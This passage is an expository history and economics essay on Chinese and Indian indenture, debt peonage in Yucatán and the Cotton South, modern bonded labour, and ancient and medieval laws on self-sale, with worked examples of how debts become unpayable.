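From 1854 workers also declared in the contract that they knew free workers and slaves earned much more, and that the other benefits made up the difference. Under another clause, nobody could use debts or promises to keep them working after the term ended. Regulations in 1860 took away much of this freedom by requiring workers who finished their eight years to sign a new contract or leave Cuba within two months at their own expense. Few could have saved the fare from wages of four pesos a month.

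In 1868, men who had finished their first eight-year term signed new contracts of six months or a year for between just over 4 and 13 pesos a month. Hu-DeHart takes this variation as a sign that they had some bargaining power. It also suggests that some of them had earned less than a third of what their labor was worth during the first term, although the planter had also paid for the original contract.

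The first ship, the *Oquendo*, reached Havana in June 1847 after 131 days at sea. Hu-DeHart gives an average death rate of 16 percent for voyages to Cuba, but if 140,000 people embarked and 124,813 landed, about 11 percent died on the way. CubaGenWeb, a genealogy site that summarizes the Chinese government's later investigation, also reports more than 10 percent. In Havana, dealers auctioned the contracts in lots at the market where they sold slaves, and planters housed the workers in the same quarters as slaves.

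### What workers told the Chinese commission

In 1873 Prince Gong, who ran China's foreign affairs, asked foreign diplomats in Peking about reports that planters were abusing Chinese workers in Cuba. The Spanish envoy denied the reports, and nobody else would confirm them on the record. The emperor then approved a commission of inquiry. Chen Lanbin, an official from the province most of the workers came from, led it with two Europeans from the Chinese customs service. Prince Gong wanted foreigners on the commission so Spain could not dismiss its findings as biased. Robert Hart, the head of the customs service, prepared 51 questions for it to ask.

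Between 17 March and 8 May 1874 the commission visited Havana and seven other towns and took testimony from 1,176 workers on plantations and in warehouses, refineries and prisons. Almost 90 percent said they had been sent to Cuba without their consent. CubaGenWeb reports the commission's finding as eight in ten having been kidnapped or swindled. That figure includes men whom brokers seized, who had agreed to nothing, and men whom brokers deceived, who may have agreed to work abroad for wages, but not in Cuba or for the wages they received there.

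The witnesses were about 2 percent of the 58,400 Chinese people in Cuba's 1872 census, and they were not a random sample. Some may have been reluctant to tell an official of their own government that they had left willingly. Other conditions discouraged complaints. Spanish officials set the hours for visits to prisons and warehouses, planters knew in advance when the commission would visit their estates, and workers who spoke risked retaliation. Commission members also saw injuries that workers blamed on their employers, including missing ears, fingers and teeth.

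There is separate evidence of kidnapping. In 1860 the viceroy Lao Chongguang raided a Spanish ship at Canton and freed more than a hundred men in chains. Western diplomats in Peking who read the commission's report told their governments that it was accurate, although some had their own reasons for wanting the trade to end. Benjamin Avery, the American envoy, feared that Chinese people would come to hate foreigners in general if the dispute with Spain went unsettled. Even if many witnesses exaggerated, force and deception must have been common ways of filling the ships to Cuba.

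Witnesses also described what happened when their contracts ended. A worker needed a certificate of completion to move around Cuba and choose a job. Officials were supposed to issue it free, but they demanded between 17 and 140 pesos, the higher sum being almost three years' pay. Men without a certificate went to holding depots, where they waited for a new employer or built public works for no pay. Of the 676 witnesses who had finished their first contract, all but five had done forced work through these depots. Ng writes that less than 2 percent of the Chinese workers who went to Cuba ever saw their homes again.

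The testimony in the Cuba Commission's published report, *Chinese emigration*, did more to help the men already in Cuba than to stop new shipments. Hansard records a British government minister, Robert Bourke, telling Parliament in June 1876 that China had halted the traffic two and a half years earlier because of reports of cruelty. That would have been around the start of 1874, before the commission reached Havana. Under a treaty signed in 1877, Spain agreed to release the Chinese workers still under contract and to pay for former workers to go home. China opened a consulate in Havana in 1879.

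### Rice prices and the decision to leave India

No comparable body of testimony exists on why Indians signed. Persaud instead studied where migrants came from and what was happening there when they left. He hypothesizes that people chose indenture as insurance against uncertain living costs at home.

In Persaud's model, a worker lives for two periods and consumes everything earned in each. Staying at home yields consumption c₁ now and an uncertain c₂ later, while the contract guarantees c in both periods. If U is the value the worker gets from consumption and β is the weight given to the future, the worker leaves when:

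(1 + β)U(c) > U(c₁) + βE[U(c₂)]

E[U(c₂)] is the average utility of next year's consumption across the good and bad years that might come. Workers are risk averse, so a bad year hurts them more than an equally good year helps them. Suppose that U is the square root of consumption and that next year at home is equally likely to bring 100 units or 36. The average is 68, but the worker values that gamble only as much as a certain 64. If this year at home were worth no more than 65, a contract guaranteeing 65 each year would be better than staying, even though home would bring more on average next year.

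To test this, Persaud used individual records such as emigration passes to trace about 250,000 people who went to Fiji, Jamaica, Natal and Suriname between 1873 and 1916 back to their home districts. Wage records were poor, so Persaud measured uncertainty by how much the price of rice had varied in each district over the previous five years, the usual length of a contract. Persaud then compared each district with itself over time, which controls for lasting differences such as distance from a port.

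In an average year, 62 percent of the districts sent at least one migrant. When a district's prices became more volatile by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the chance that it sent anyone rose by almost 3 percentage points. When Persaud adjusted for conditions that affected all of India in the same year, the estimate fell to about 1.5 points and was only weakly significant. Among districts that sent migrants, the same increase in volatility was associated with about 5 percent more migrants, but this effect was smaller and no longer significant after the same adjustment.

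The effect was larger for Natal than for the other three colonies together. This fits the insurance explanation, because only Natal guaranteed food for the whole contract. The comparison between colonies is less secure, however, because Persaud did not adjust it for events that affected every district in the same year.

The evidence therefore supports a modest role for uncertainty at home, but it does not show that recruits knew what they were accepting. Unstable prices could make people more willing to believe a recruiter, and recruiters may have worked harder in districts where they expected desperate people. Persaud cites a study by Bishnupriya Gupta and Anand Swamy, who found that workers who went to the tea plantations of Assam, in northeastern India, took more coercive contracts when recruiters had misled them or told them too little.

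The contract also insured workers only as far as the planter honored it. A longer working day or expensive rations could reduce the value of the fixed wage, and the worker could not leave for an employer who paid more. Persaud argues in *Why sell oneself into (temporary) slavery?*, a summary for the Economic History Society, that people might accept these losses for the sake of certainty, and calls the result a form of temporary slavery.

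### Slavery or a hard bargain

Critics compared Indian indenture to slavery from the start. The British abolitionist John Scoble visited plantations in British Guiana in 1838–40 and called the transport of Indians a slave trade, according to Kumar's *Coolies of the Empire*. Lord John Russell, later prime minister, worried in early parliamentary debates about a "new system of slavery". Hugh Tinker used the phrase as the title of his 1974 history of Indian indenture, in which he argued that the system gave plantations cheap labor with few restrictions and "the maximum of leverage against the workers".

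Other historians put more weight on what migrants chose and gained. Pieter Emmer argued that indenture let many of them, especially women, escape poverty and social constraints at home. David Northrup stressed that indentured migrants left for reasons similar to those of the free Europeans who emigrated in the same century. Marina Carter showed that workers who had returned to India from Mauritius recruited others from their own villages. Brij Lal, who studied the migrants to Fiji, found abuses in recruitment but little systematic fraud, and thought most recruits were ignorant of the contract rather than deliberately misled.

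Tinker's case rests mainly on what happened after workers landed, while his critics draw more on why people went. Employers could have workers punished for leaving, and the British government disallowed the early laws of Mauritius because they reduced an indentured servant almost to the level of a slave. On the other side, indentured Indians sent and received thousands of letters, and many went home at the end of their contracts. Persaud found that a district was more likely to send migrants if it had sent some in the previous year, so bad news from abroad does not seem to have stopped recruitment. But recruiters returning to places where they had succeeded could produce the same pattern.

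Both accounts can be accurate for the same person, who might have had good reasons for signing in Calcutta and found two years later that he was trapped. The argument that workers chose indenture is much weaker for Cuba, where most witnesses denied having agreed at all. The Cuban historian Juan Pérez de la Riva called the system there Chinese slavery. Hu-DeHart objects that even a well-treated slave was legally property for life, whereas the Chinese workers knew they were free men under contract and filed complaints when their employers broke it, though these complaints usually achieved little.

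Workers could walk home from a bad employer in the next village, but leaving one in Trinidad meant a very expensive voyage. In Cuba, the cost of the voyage home made the right to leave at the end of the contract almost worthless. Only 1,887 Chinese workers returned home from Cuba and Peru between 1880 and 1885, according to Chinese records that Hu-DeHart cites.

Language limited what workers could learn before signing and whom they could complain to afterward. Most recruits could not check a recruiter's description of a colony they had never seen. Abroad, they needed interpreters to deal with courts and the police unless an official spoke their language. Chen could question many of the Chinese workers in Cuba directly only because he came from the same province.

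A recruit in India could compare at least two offers, one from a recruiter and one from an employer at home. After landing he had a single employer, whom he had not chosen and who also controlled his housing, his medical care and often his food. Indian workers could not negotiate with several buyers before they signed, as eighteenth-century redemptioners in Philadelphia had been able to do. A planter who treated them badly did not have to worry that they would go to his neighbor.

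Governments could have made up for some of these disadvantages. British India appointed a Protector of Emigrants in Calcutta, suspended recruitment for some colonies, and made the Dutch set up similar supervision in Suriname before allowing migration there. These measures were slow to help workers overseas. *South Asian Indentured Labour* (2021) describes an early official inquiry that led to a crackdown on recruiters in Calcutta, but the East India Company, which then governed India, had no authority in Mauritius. Many of the workers who had spoken to the inquiry went to a Mauritian police station and asked to be arrested so that they would be sent home as criminals. The Chinese in Cuba had no consul until the trade had ended.

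### The campaign that ended Indian indenture

Mohandas Gandhi first became an activist among indentured Indians in South Africa. In the 1890s he organized opposition to Natal's tax on Indians who had finished their contracts. The colony had originally proposed a tax of £25 a year, more than four years' pay for an indentured worker. Gandhi and his allies argued that Natal used indenture to keep Indians poor and immobile, and pointed to the segregation that free Indians also faced. In his autobiography he cited the tax and Indians' inferior status in the colony as reasons for opposing the whole system.

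After returning to India in the 1910s, Gandhi joined other nationalists who saw indenture as a way to exploit Indian labor for low wages. Thousands of Indians continued to sign up until 1917, when the government in India stopped recruitment under nationalist pressure. The last workers finished their contracts in the early 1920s.

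## How a debt to an employer becomes too large to work off

An indentured worker in Trinidad or Cuba knew how many years he owed, and in Cuba an advance on his wages did not lengthen his term. A worker who must serve until he repays a loan has no fixed term. How long he serves depends on the size of the debt, the interest on it and what he can save from his pay. In debt peonage, the employer has some control over each of these.

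### When a debt shrinks

Suppose a worker borrows 100 from his employer at 20 percent a year. He earns 70 a year and his keep (food, housing and clothing) costs 45, which leaves 25 to put toward the debt. The first year's interest is 20, so the debt falls by only 5, to 95. In the second year the interest is 19 and the debt falls by 6. He clears it in about nine years, after paying about 221 in total.

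If w is the yearly wage, k the cost of keep, r the interest rate and D the debt, the debt shrinks only if:

w − k > rD

When that holds, the formula for the length of an English servant's indenture also gives the number of years he needs, with the debt in place of the cost of the passage:

T = ln[(w − k) / (w − k − rD)] / ln(1 + r)

The London merchant in effect solved it once, before the servant signed. For a debtor, the numbers can change every year.

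Small changes matter a great deal because the worker starts with only 5 to spare after interest. If the price of his keep rises by 10 percent, to 49.5, he has only 0.5 to spare. He still owes 87 after ten years and needs about 20 years in all to clear the debt. If instead his keep still costs 45 but his wage is 60, he cannot cover the interest, and the debt more than doubles in ten years even if he never borrows again.

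| Change to the starting terms | Left after keep each year | Time to clear the debt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | About 9 years |
| No interest | 25 | 4 years |
| One fine of 10 in the second year | 25 | Almost 11 years |
| Keep costs 10 percent more | 20.5 | About 20 years |
| Interest of 25 percent | 25 | Never; it stays at 100 |
| A new advance of 5 every year | 25 | Never; it stays at 100 |
| Wage of 60 | 15 | Never; it reaches 230 after ten years |

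Genicot's *Child Bonded Labor*, an overview of the economics of the practice, describes employers who charge very high interest, pay low wages, deduct the cost of equipment and fine workers for faulty work. Some also take advantage of borrowers who cannot read the accounts or check the sums, and in many cases the debt grows while the family works. An employer who runs the only store can raise workers' living costs without cutting their wages. He also decides whether to lend again when a worker's child falls ill.

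An ordinary lender wants his money back, but an employer may do better if the worker never repays, because a worker without debts can leave or ask for higher pay.

### Henequen estates in Yucatán

Henequen is a Mexican agave whose fibers made twine for American harvesting machines. Exports from the state of Yucatán rose from less than 6 million kilos in 1875 to 81 million in 1900, and the plant needed weeding and cutting all year. Estate owners relied on resident workers, most of them Maya, who owed them money. By one estimate, there were about 21,000 of these indebted workers in 1880 and 125,000 in 1910. The American journalist John Kenneth Turner, who described the estates in 1910, called the system slavery and claimed that the owners did not care how large a worker's debt was.

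Alston, Mattiace and Nonnenmacher (2008), in *Coercion, Culture and Debt Contracts*, checked such claims against the records of one estate, Itzincab-Cámara. Its debt book has entries for about 172 workers, mostly from 1906 to 1912. The 64 who were there at the start and still working in 1914 owed an average of 125 pesos in 1912. An unskilled man earned about 5 pesos a week, so this was roughly 25 weeks' pay.

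The estate recorded no interest on these debts, so a man who paid half a peso a week toward a debt of 125 pesos would have cleared it in under five years. But most balances neither fell nor grew much. Over six years, 37 of the 64 workers borrowed less than 10 additional pesos, if any.

More than half of the money lent to continuing workers paid for weddings. Secundino May, who was born on the estate, owed 13.51 pesos at thirteen. In December 1910 he borrowed 65 pesos to marry, and the following April he borrowed another 14 for furniture, which took his debt to 92.51 pesos. *Coercion, Culture, and Contracts* (2009), the published version of the study, reports that workers never repaid most of their marriage debts. The repayment condition does not explain why these men stayed in debt, because their wages could probably have covered repayment and the owner was not trying to collect.

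The debt mattered when a worker wanted to leave. Under a state law of 1882, the authorities could prosecute a worker who left without paying and arrest a landowner who hid him. A worker could leave legally by asking for a *carta cuenta*, a statement of the debt, and finding another owner willing to pay it off. Itzincab-Cámara bought the debts of at least ten workers in this way between 1908 and 1910. It also charged some runaways for the cost of catching them. In 1912 the owner wrote off the debts of workers who had died, but not the debts of those who had fled.

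Even a worker with no debt had few places to go. Estates had taken over much of the villages' common land and controlled the natural wells in a region without rivers. Men who did not live on an estate could be called up for militia service and unpaid road work. In some years locusts and drought destroyed the maize crop, and villagers had to choose between going hungry and working on an estate.

Itzincab-Cámara was probably a better place to work than most. The owner's family employed a teacher and gave each widow a peso a week. Owners elsewhere may have destroyed their books after the Mexican Revolution, and the surviving books may come from estates with less to hide. The travelers Channing Arnold and Frederick Frost claimed in 1909 that owners falsified the accounts of workers who tried to leave. Some writers reported inflated prices at company stores, while others found that owners at times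 sold food cheaply to prevent unrest.

### Debts as signing payments

Some historians argue that a large debt could be a sign of a worker's bargaining power. Employers who were short of labor had to offer workers something, and an advance that nobody expected back was in effect a signing bonus. On this view, a man who owed 200 pesos had obtained more from his employer than a man who owed 50.

Part of the Yucatán evidence supports this. Between 1905 and 1912 the price of henequen fell by about a third. Itzincab-Cámara kept wages the same but cut new loans by 60 percent, as an employer might cut bonuses in a bad year. The ten workers whose debts it bought owed about 197 pesos each on arrival, well above the average. Some of the men who transferred had skilled jobs.

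A signing payment and a debt trap should leave different traces in an employer's records.

| Evidence | Signing payment | Debt trap | Itzincab-Cámara |
|---|---|---|---|
| When labor is scarce | Advances rise | Advances need not rise | New loans fell as the boom weakened |
| Who owes most | Workers whom other employers want | Workers with the least left after keep | Skilled men averaged 151 pesos, unskilled men 124 |
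| Balance over time | Jumps with an advance, then changes little | Climbs through interest, fines and store charges | Jumped at marriage, then changed little |
| Pay for the same task | At least as high as a free worker's | Lower than a free worker's | 37.5 centavos for weeding a plot, against 25 for outside workers |
| Leaving with a debt | Employer bears the loss or a rival pays | Employer has the worker brought back | Rivals could pay, but the estate also pursued runaways |

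The pay comparison may make the estate look better than it was, because owners in Yucatán commonly required some unpaid work from residents each day. Even so, four of the five rows fit the signing payment better. The last row matters most for whether the workers were free. The 65 pesos May received for his wedding made him better off that day, but also raised the cost of leaving by the same amount. An advance that is generous when a worker accepts it can still help keep him with the employer for the rest of his life.

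Beginning in 1914, revolutionary governors in Yucatán issued decrees on estate labor, the first of which banned debt peonage and cancelled workers' debts. *The Organization of Hacienda Labor during the Mexican Revolution* (Mattiace and Nonnenmacher, 2014) reports that the ban immediately weakened the old system. That would be surprising if the debts had only been bonuses that the workers had already spent. But later decrees also changed other rules on estate labor, so the later changes cannot all be due to the end of peonage.

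### Store credit in the Cotton South

After the American Civil War, many former slaves rented small plots instead of working in gangs on a plantation. Ransom and Sutch's *The trap of debt peonage* reports that by 1880, four in five Black farmers in the cotton-growing region rented their land, and more than two-thirds of these tenants were sharecroppers, who paid their rent with part of the crop. About a quarter of white farm operators were also sharecroppers. Tenants had to feed their families for months before they had cotton to sell, and they usually got credit from the local store.

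*Debt Peonage in the Cotton South After the Civil War* (Ransom and Sutch, 1972) argues that this credit kept farmers poor. Stores were far enough apart for each merchant to have a local monopoly. He could charge very high prices for goods bought on credit, and he lent only to customers who grew cotton. Growing cotton left tenants less land for their own corn, so they had to buy more of their food from him.

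Interest could be included in the price of goods bought on credit. If a sack of meal cost $1.00 in cash and $1.25 on credit, a tenant who paid for it six months later, after the harvest, would be paying 25 percent for half a year, or about 50 percent a year. At that rate, a tenant who owed $100 would need $50 a year left over from his share of the crop to keep the debt from growing. If the price of cotton fell or the crop failed, he started the next year owing more.

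People at the time complained strongly about this system. Ransom and Sutch's article opens with a passage describing how the system reduced its victims to "a coarse species of servile slavery". An 1887 report by North Carolina's labor commissioner includes the view that lending against the coming crop had harmed the state more than droughts, floods or storms.

Critics of Ransom and Sutch question whether merchants had this much power. Lending to people who owned almost nothing was risky, and merchants would have charged everyone more to cover the debts they could not collect. Interest rates also differed between American regions for other reasons. Farmers may have chosen cotton because it paid better than corn, even without pressure from a merchant. To settle the dispute, historians would need to know whether merchants earned more than they needed to cover their costs and losses.

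A rate of 50 percent would use up the surplus a tenant needed to get out of debt, whether the store charged it because it had a monopoly or only to cover its losses. A second store nearby would have lowered prices only in the first case.

A tenant who owed money to a store was not necessarily a peon, because the merchant was often not his employer and a tenant who gave up his plot could try to find another landlord. His position was closer to a Yucatán worker's when the landlord was also the lender and state law punished people who quit while they owed an advance.

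### Bonded labor in South Asia

In India, employers have bound workers with very small loans. A 1996 Human Rights Watch investigation, cited by Genicot, found that loans secured on a child's labor averaged between 500 and 7,500 rupees, depending on the industry and the child's age and skill. Families usually borrow to pay for food, medical care, a wedding or a funeral, or to repay another debt. If a loan this small takes years to work off, the reason is more likely its terms than its size.

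The borrower may not know what the terms will be. In one economic model of bonded labor, a laborer needs a loan, can offer only his future work as security, and has little choice of lender. Some landlords manipulate the terms so that he cannot repay and becomes bonded, and he cannot tell whether his landlord is one of them.

Even a careful borrower could be caught after agreeing to the starting terms in the table above. Suppose nine landlords in ten would keep to those terms, and the tenth would cut the wage to 60 once the laborer had spent the money. A laborer with a sick child might sensibly accept that small risk, but if he gets the tenth landlord, he will never clear the debt. The landlord can keep him only with some way to make him work off the debt, and only if no other lender will refinance it. If another lender would advance the laborer 100 at a lower rate, he could pay the landlord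 and leave.

Employers also use advances to secure labor for the season, much as the revisionists suggest for Mexico. Genicot cites a study by Augendra Bhukuth of brick kilns in Tamil Nadu, in southern India, where owners paid workers in advance to make sure they had enough labor from the countryside. The sociologist Jan Breman found that among the *hali*, bonded farm servants in Gujarat, both master and servant tried to keep the relationship going as long as possible. Given these cases, we can't assume that every long-standing debt in South Asia results from manipulated accounts. Ledgers like the one from Itzincab-Cámara would help to distinguish manipulated debts from others, but employers who cheat their workers have a strong reason not to keep accurate ones.

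### How children come to owe the debt

Some parents pledge a child's labor when they take the loan. In parts of West Africa, debtors who could not pay gave children to their creditors as household servants. In other families the child takes over the debt when a parent dies or can no longer work. Genicot cites a clause of Magna Carta as evidence that people in England could inherit debts in about 1200. Today children generally do not owe any part of a parent's debt that exceeds the value of the estate. Where bondage persists, employers ignore this rule, and families may not know about it or be able to enforce it.

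Inheritance can make a debt permanent even if the heir earns more. The debt of the worker on 60 a year grows from 100 to about 127 in four years. If his son then takes it over and earns 70, a wage that would have cleared the original 100 in about nine years, he has 25 left after keep. The interest is now just over 25, so he will never clear the debt. On these terms, the largest debt anyone could work off is a little under 125. A child's wage makes this worse. At Itzincab-Cámara in 1914, boys earned an average of 1.54 pesos a week, less than a third of a man's pay.

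Children can also work off a debt without formally inheriting it. In South Asian brick kilns they work beside their bonded parents, according to *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2022), a joint report by the United Nations' labor and migration agencies (ILO and IOM) and the human rights group Walk Free. The report also describes child migrants from Asia and Africa who reach Europe owing smugglers for the journey. In Nepal, long-established forms of farm bondage called Haliya and Kamaiya have included children.

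The owner of the Yucatán estate wrote off workers' debts when they died, but a family could still remain in peonage for generations. May had grown up there, where his father worked, and already owed 13.51 pesos at thirteen. People on the estate usually borrowed from the owner to marry and furnish a house.

An adult can be said to have agreed to the loan, but Genicot argues that bondage is clearly involuntary for the child, whatever the parent intended. Some parents may be choosing the least bad option for the whole family, and others may care more about the money than about the child, but the lender gets the same security in either case.

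Genicot repeats Human Rights Watch's 1996 estimate of 15 million bonded children in India alone, more than four times the 3.3 million children whom the 2022 report counts in all forms of forced labor worldwide. Bondage has probably declined since 1996, but the difference is too large to be explained by a decline alone. The two estimates use different definitions and methods, and the 2022 report warns that its figure for children may be only a small part of the total because data are limited.

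### Forced labor and debt today

The ILO, Walk Free and IOM estimate that 27.6 million people, or 3.5 in every thousand, were in forced labor on any given day in 2021. Forced labor here means working involuntarily under threat of a penalty, and it includes many people who took a job willingly and later could not leave it. Of the 27.6 million, states forced about 3.9 million to work, and 6.3 million were in commercial sexual exploitation. The other 17 million or so worked for private employers on farms and building sites, in factories and homes, and in other businesses.

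About a fifth of the adults in this last group, a little over 3 million people, were in debt bondage. The share was highest in mining.

| Sector | Share of adults in forced labor who were in debt bondage |
|---|---|
| Mining and quarrying | 43 percent |
| Agriculture | 31 percent |
| Construction | 27 percent |
| Services and domestic work | About 19 percent |
| Manufacturing | 14 percent |

The 2021 estimate in Walk Free's *Global findings* is still the newest global figure. The Standard's *269,000 Kenyans estimated to be living in modern slavery* (2026), a news report from an anti-slavery conference in Nairobi, cites the same year's total. Bukeni Waruzi of Free the Slaves said at the conference that the total was probably an undercount because many victims never appear in statistics.

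Most figures for private employers come from household surveys, which depend on what workers know and will tell an interviewer. The ILO, Walk Free and the IOM count someone as bonded if an employer or recruiter forces them to work off a debt, or if the employer manipulates the debt to make them accept worse work, for example by threatening to double it unless they work all night to finish an order. Only about 5 percent of adults in this group reported such manipulation, compared with about 20 percent in debt bondage.

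Some workers may not realize that an employer has padded their account, so 5 percent is probably too low. Even if the true figure were twice as high, about half of the bonded adults would owe a debt that nobody had manipulated. Most workers at Itzincab-Cámara seem to have owed debts of this kind. Accurate accounts and fair store prices would not free these people as long as their employers could punish them for leaving before they had paid.

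## Selling oneself in ancient and medieval law

For almost four thousand years, governments have tried to keep debts from binding people for life. Some limited the years of service. Others let relatives buy a debtor back, freed servants when the owner died, or forbade lenders to take a borrower's body as security. Many also accepted that a hungry person might sell himself.

### Three years of service in Babylon

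Section 117 of the laws of Hammurabi, who ruled Babylon in the eighteenth century BC, deals with a man who cannot pay a debt and sells his wife, son or daughter, or hands them over for forced labor. They work in the buyer's house for three years and go free in the fourth. In L. W. King's translation, reproduced in the Ancient History Sourcebook's *Hammurabi's Code of Laws*, the debtor can also sell himself. Martha Roth's more recent translation mentions only his family. On her reading, the law limited what a man could do to his dependants and did not cover self-sale.

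A creditor could also seize and hold a person over an unpaid debt. If the captive died naturally, the creditor was not liable. If a free captive died from blows or ill-treatment, the creditor's son was put to death. If the captive was a slave, the creditor paid a third of a mina of gold and lost the loan. The three-year limit did not apply to slaves, and a merchant who received one for a debt could rent or sell him to someone else. But if a slave woman had borne the debtor's children, he had to refund the merchant's money, and she went free.

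Hammurabi also gave farmers relief before they had to sell anyone. Under section 48, a debtor whose crop fails through storm or drought owes his creditor no grain that year and "washes his debt-tablet in water".

Mesopotamian kings sometimes cancelled debts and freed debt slaves by decree, a tradition that Blok and Krul (2017) describe in *Debt and Its Aftermath*. Hammurabi's successors kept issuing such decrees. They would have had less reason to if every debt servant had gone home in the fourth year, so creditors may often have ignored the three-year limit.

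### Six years, or until the Jubilee

The Hebrew Bible has three sets of rules on Israelites who became slaves through poverty. In Exodus 21, a Hebrew slave serves six years and leaves in the seventh without paying anything. If his master gave him a wife, she and their children stay behind. If he wants to stay with them, he can declare that he loves his master, his wife and his children. The master then pierces his ear with an awl against a doorpost, and he serves for life.

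*The Hebrew Slave* (2015) describes the man as volunteering to stay, but his master had set the terms of the choice. A master who wanted to keep a good worker past the sixth year could find him a wife.

Exodus has a different rule for a daughter sold by her father. According to Bible Odyssey's *Slavery in the Hebrew Bible*, the buyer acquired her permanently as a wife, while Deuteronomy 15 gives women the same six-year limit as men. In the text printed in Intertextual Bible's *Texts in Conversation*, Deuteronomy also requires a master to supply a freed servant from his own flock, threshing floor and winepress, so someone who had sold himself out of poverty would not leave with nothing.

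Under Leviticus 25, an Israelite who sold himself to another Israelite had to be treated as a hired man, and he and his children went free at the Jubilee, every fiftieth year, rather than after six years. These protections did not cover foreigners, whom an Israelite could keep for life and leave to his sons. If an Israelite sold himself to a foreigner living in the country, a brother, uncle or cousin could buy him back, or he could buy himself back if he found the money.

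Under the rules in Knowing Jesus' *Leviticus 25:39-55*, the price of redemption fell with every year of service, so the sale price was in effect wages paid in advance. If a man sold himself for 60 shekels 30 years before the Jubilee, each year of his work was worth 2 shekels. A brother who redeemed him after 20 years would pay 20 shekels for the remaining ten.

Under Leviticus, a man who sold himself a year before the Jubilee would serve for one year, but a man who sold himself just after it would probably die before the next one. The biblical scholar Jeffrey Tigay, cited in My Jewish Learning's *Slavery in the Bible*, stresses that only Leviticus ties release to the Jubilee. *Slavery in the Bible* concludes that Leviticus is concerned less with the individual than with the family, because the man's descendants would regain their freedom and land even if he did not.

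Rabbis treated all three sets of rules as equally binding. Konrad Schmid, quoted in Intertextual Bible, considers it an open question how to read them together. Lewis notes in *Making Law Grip* that scholars also disagree about whether people followed these laws or scribes composed them as an academic exercise. There is better evidence for bondage than for release. In the eighth century BC the prophet Amos twice condemned the wealthy for selling the poor. In Jeremiah 34, the slaveholders of Jerusalem agree to free their Hebrew slaves and then take them back.

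### Loans on the body in Athens and Rome

In Athens, some poor people who could not pay their debts ended up as slaves abroad. Solon reformed the city's laws early in the sixth century BC. He claimed in his poems to have brought some of these people home, and to have freed others who trembled before masters in Attica, the territory around Athens. He also banned loans secured on the borrower's person. Another of his laws stopped men from selling their daughters and sisters, unless the woman had lost her virginity. Lewis infers from this that the heads of Athenian households had extraordinary power over their members before the law.

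Historians disagree about how far the ban on such loans went. M. I. Finley believed that it abolished debt bondage altogether. Harris (2010), in *Did Solon Abolish Debt-Bondage?*, argues instead that Solon stopped creditors from enslaving people who defaulted, but that a debtor could still work for his creditor until he had paid. An Athenian in that position would have kept his legal status, and nobody could have sold him overseas.

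Blok and Krul write that Solon cancelled all debts and drew on the Mesopotamian decrees, which he may have heard about on his travels. Lewis is more cautious about the later accounts of Solon's reforms, because ancient writers were already arguing about the nature of his debt measure, which suggests that they knew little about its exact content.

In early Rome, a borrower could bind himself to a lender in a ceremony with bronze and scales called *nexum*. Roman writers gave different accounts of it, and historians still dispute whether the borrower went into bondage at once or only if he failed to repay. Under the Twelve Tables, Rome's law code of the mid-fifth century BC, a debtor who lost in court had thirty days to pay. After that, the creditor could keep him in chains for sixty days and present him on three market days in case someone would pay the debt. If nobody did, the creditor could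 kill him or sell him abroad, across the Tiber.

The historian Livy, writing about three centuries later, tells how *nexum* ended. A young man named Gaius Publilius had bound himself to a lender, Lucius Papirius, for a debt his father had left. When he refused Papirius's sexual advances, Papirius had him stripped and whipped. Publilius ran into the street, a crowd took him to the Senate, and the consuls proposed a law, the *lex Poetelia Papiria*. Under this law, a lender had a claim on the debtor's goods but not on his body. Livy dates it to 326 BC, though other evidence points to 313.

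Livy's story may be a legend attached to a real law. The law stopped borrowers from pledging themselves in advance, but Roman courts still let creditors hold people who had lost a lawsuit over a debt.

### The Roman who shared his own price

Later Roman law did not allow free people to be sold. The jurist Callistratus wrote that no private agreement could make one person another's slave. A father could go to court to free a son who did not want to claim his own freedom, because a son's slavery brought grief and disgrace to his relatives.

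Roman law banned the sale of free people, but a Roman over twenty who let someone sell him and took part of the money could lose the right to claim his freedom. The rule was aimed at a fraud that the ban had made possible. A free man of twenty-five could pose as a slave, have a friend sell him to a stranger for 2,000 sesterces, and split the money with the friend. Without the rule, he could then go to court, prove that he was born free and leave, and the buyer would lose both his money and his slave.

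To prevent this, the magistrate refused to hear the man's claim, so he remained a slave. Jurists whose opinions survive in the *Digest*, the collection that the emperor Justinian issued in the sixth century, worked out when this should happen:

- If the buyer knew that the man was free, nobody had deceived him, and the man could claim his freedom. But if that buyer sold him to someone who did not know, he lost the right.
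- A seller under twenty kept the right to claim, unless he was still in slavery after his twentieth birthday and took a share of the price then.
- Someone who had acted under force or fear had not committed fraud.
- If the law did let a swindler go free, the buyer could sue him for double what he had paid.
- The emperor Hadrian allowed some people who had sold themselves to bring a claim if they gave back their share.
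- A woman who lost the right to claim freedom also lost it for the children she bore in slavery.

Jurists even asked what should happen if two people bought a man together and only one of them knew he was free. Rio (2012), in *Self-sale and Voluntary Entry into Unfreedom, 300–1100*, treats such puzzles as exercises in assigning blame. She thinks most real cases were simpler, because people usually sold themselves locally and everyone knew what was happening. Courts could rarely prove what each party had known, so they looked at whether the man had received any of the money, since someone who was really a slave would not have received any.

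The penalty for the fraud was to remain a slave, which an honest self-seller had already agreed to do. He could make his sale binding by taking a share of the price, so the law enforced self-sale even though it condemned the practice. Justinian's legal textbook listed self-sale with birth and capture as a way of becoming a slave.

People also sold themselves for reasons other than hunger. Jacques Ramin and Paul Veyne argued in 1981 that self-sale was widespread and that some people used it to become estate managers or business agents. A character in Petronius's *Satyricon* sold himself into slavery because being freed by a Roman would make him a citizen. Walter Scheidel and others doubt that many people did this, and no surviving evidence shows how many did.

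Emperors sometimes annulled these arrangements when someone appealed. In the third century, Valerian and Gallienus rejected a document in which a man had declared himself a slave under duress, and added that it would have been void even without the duress. Ramin and Veyne had trouble reconciling such rulings with their view that emperors tolerated self-sale. Rio explains that emperors objected to people changing their status privately. In the same documents, they often ruled against informal grants of freedom, although freeing a slave was legal with the proper procedure. Status also affected who owed tax, and many of the rulings came from Diocletian, whose new tax system depended on counting people.

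According to Rio, the Byzantine emperor Leo VI was the only emperor who seriously tried to stop self-sale. In the late ninth century he ordered that both buyer and seller be flogged and that the seller stay free. Leo complained that people were selling themselves all the time. He allowed it only for a free person who wanted to marry a slave whose master refused to free the slave.

### What early medieval self-sellers bargained for

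Rio argues that the written sources from 300 to 1100 give a misleading picture of self-sale. Roman and Byzantine lawmakers described the seller as perverse and deserving of slavery, while Christian writers portrayed the seller as a helpless victim and blamed everyone else.

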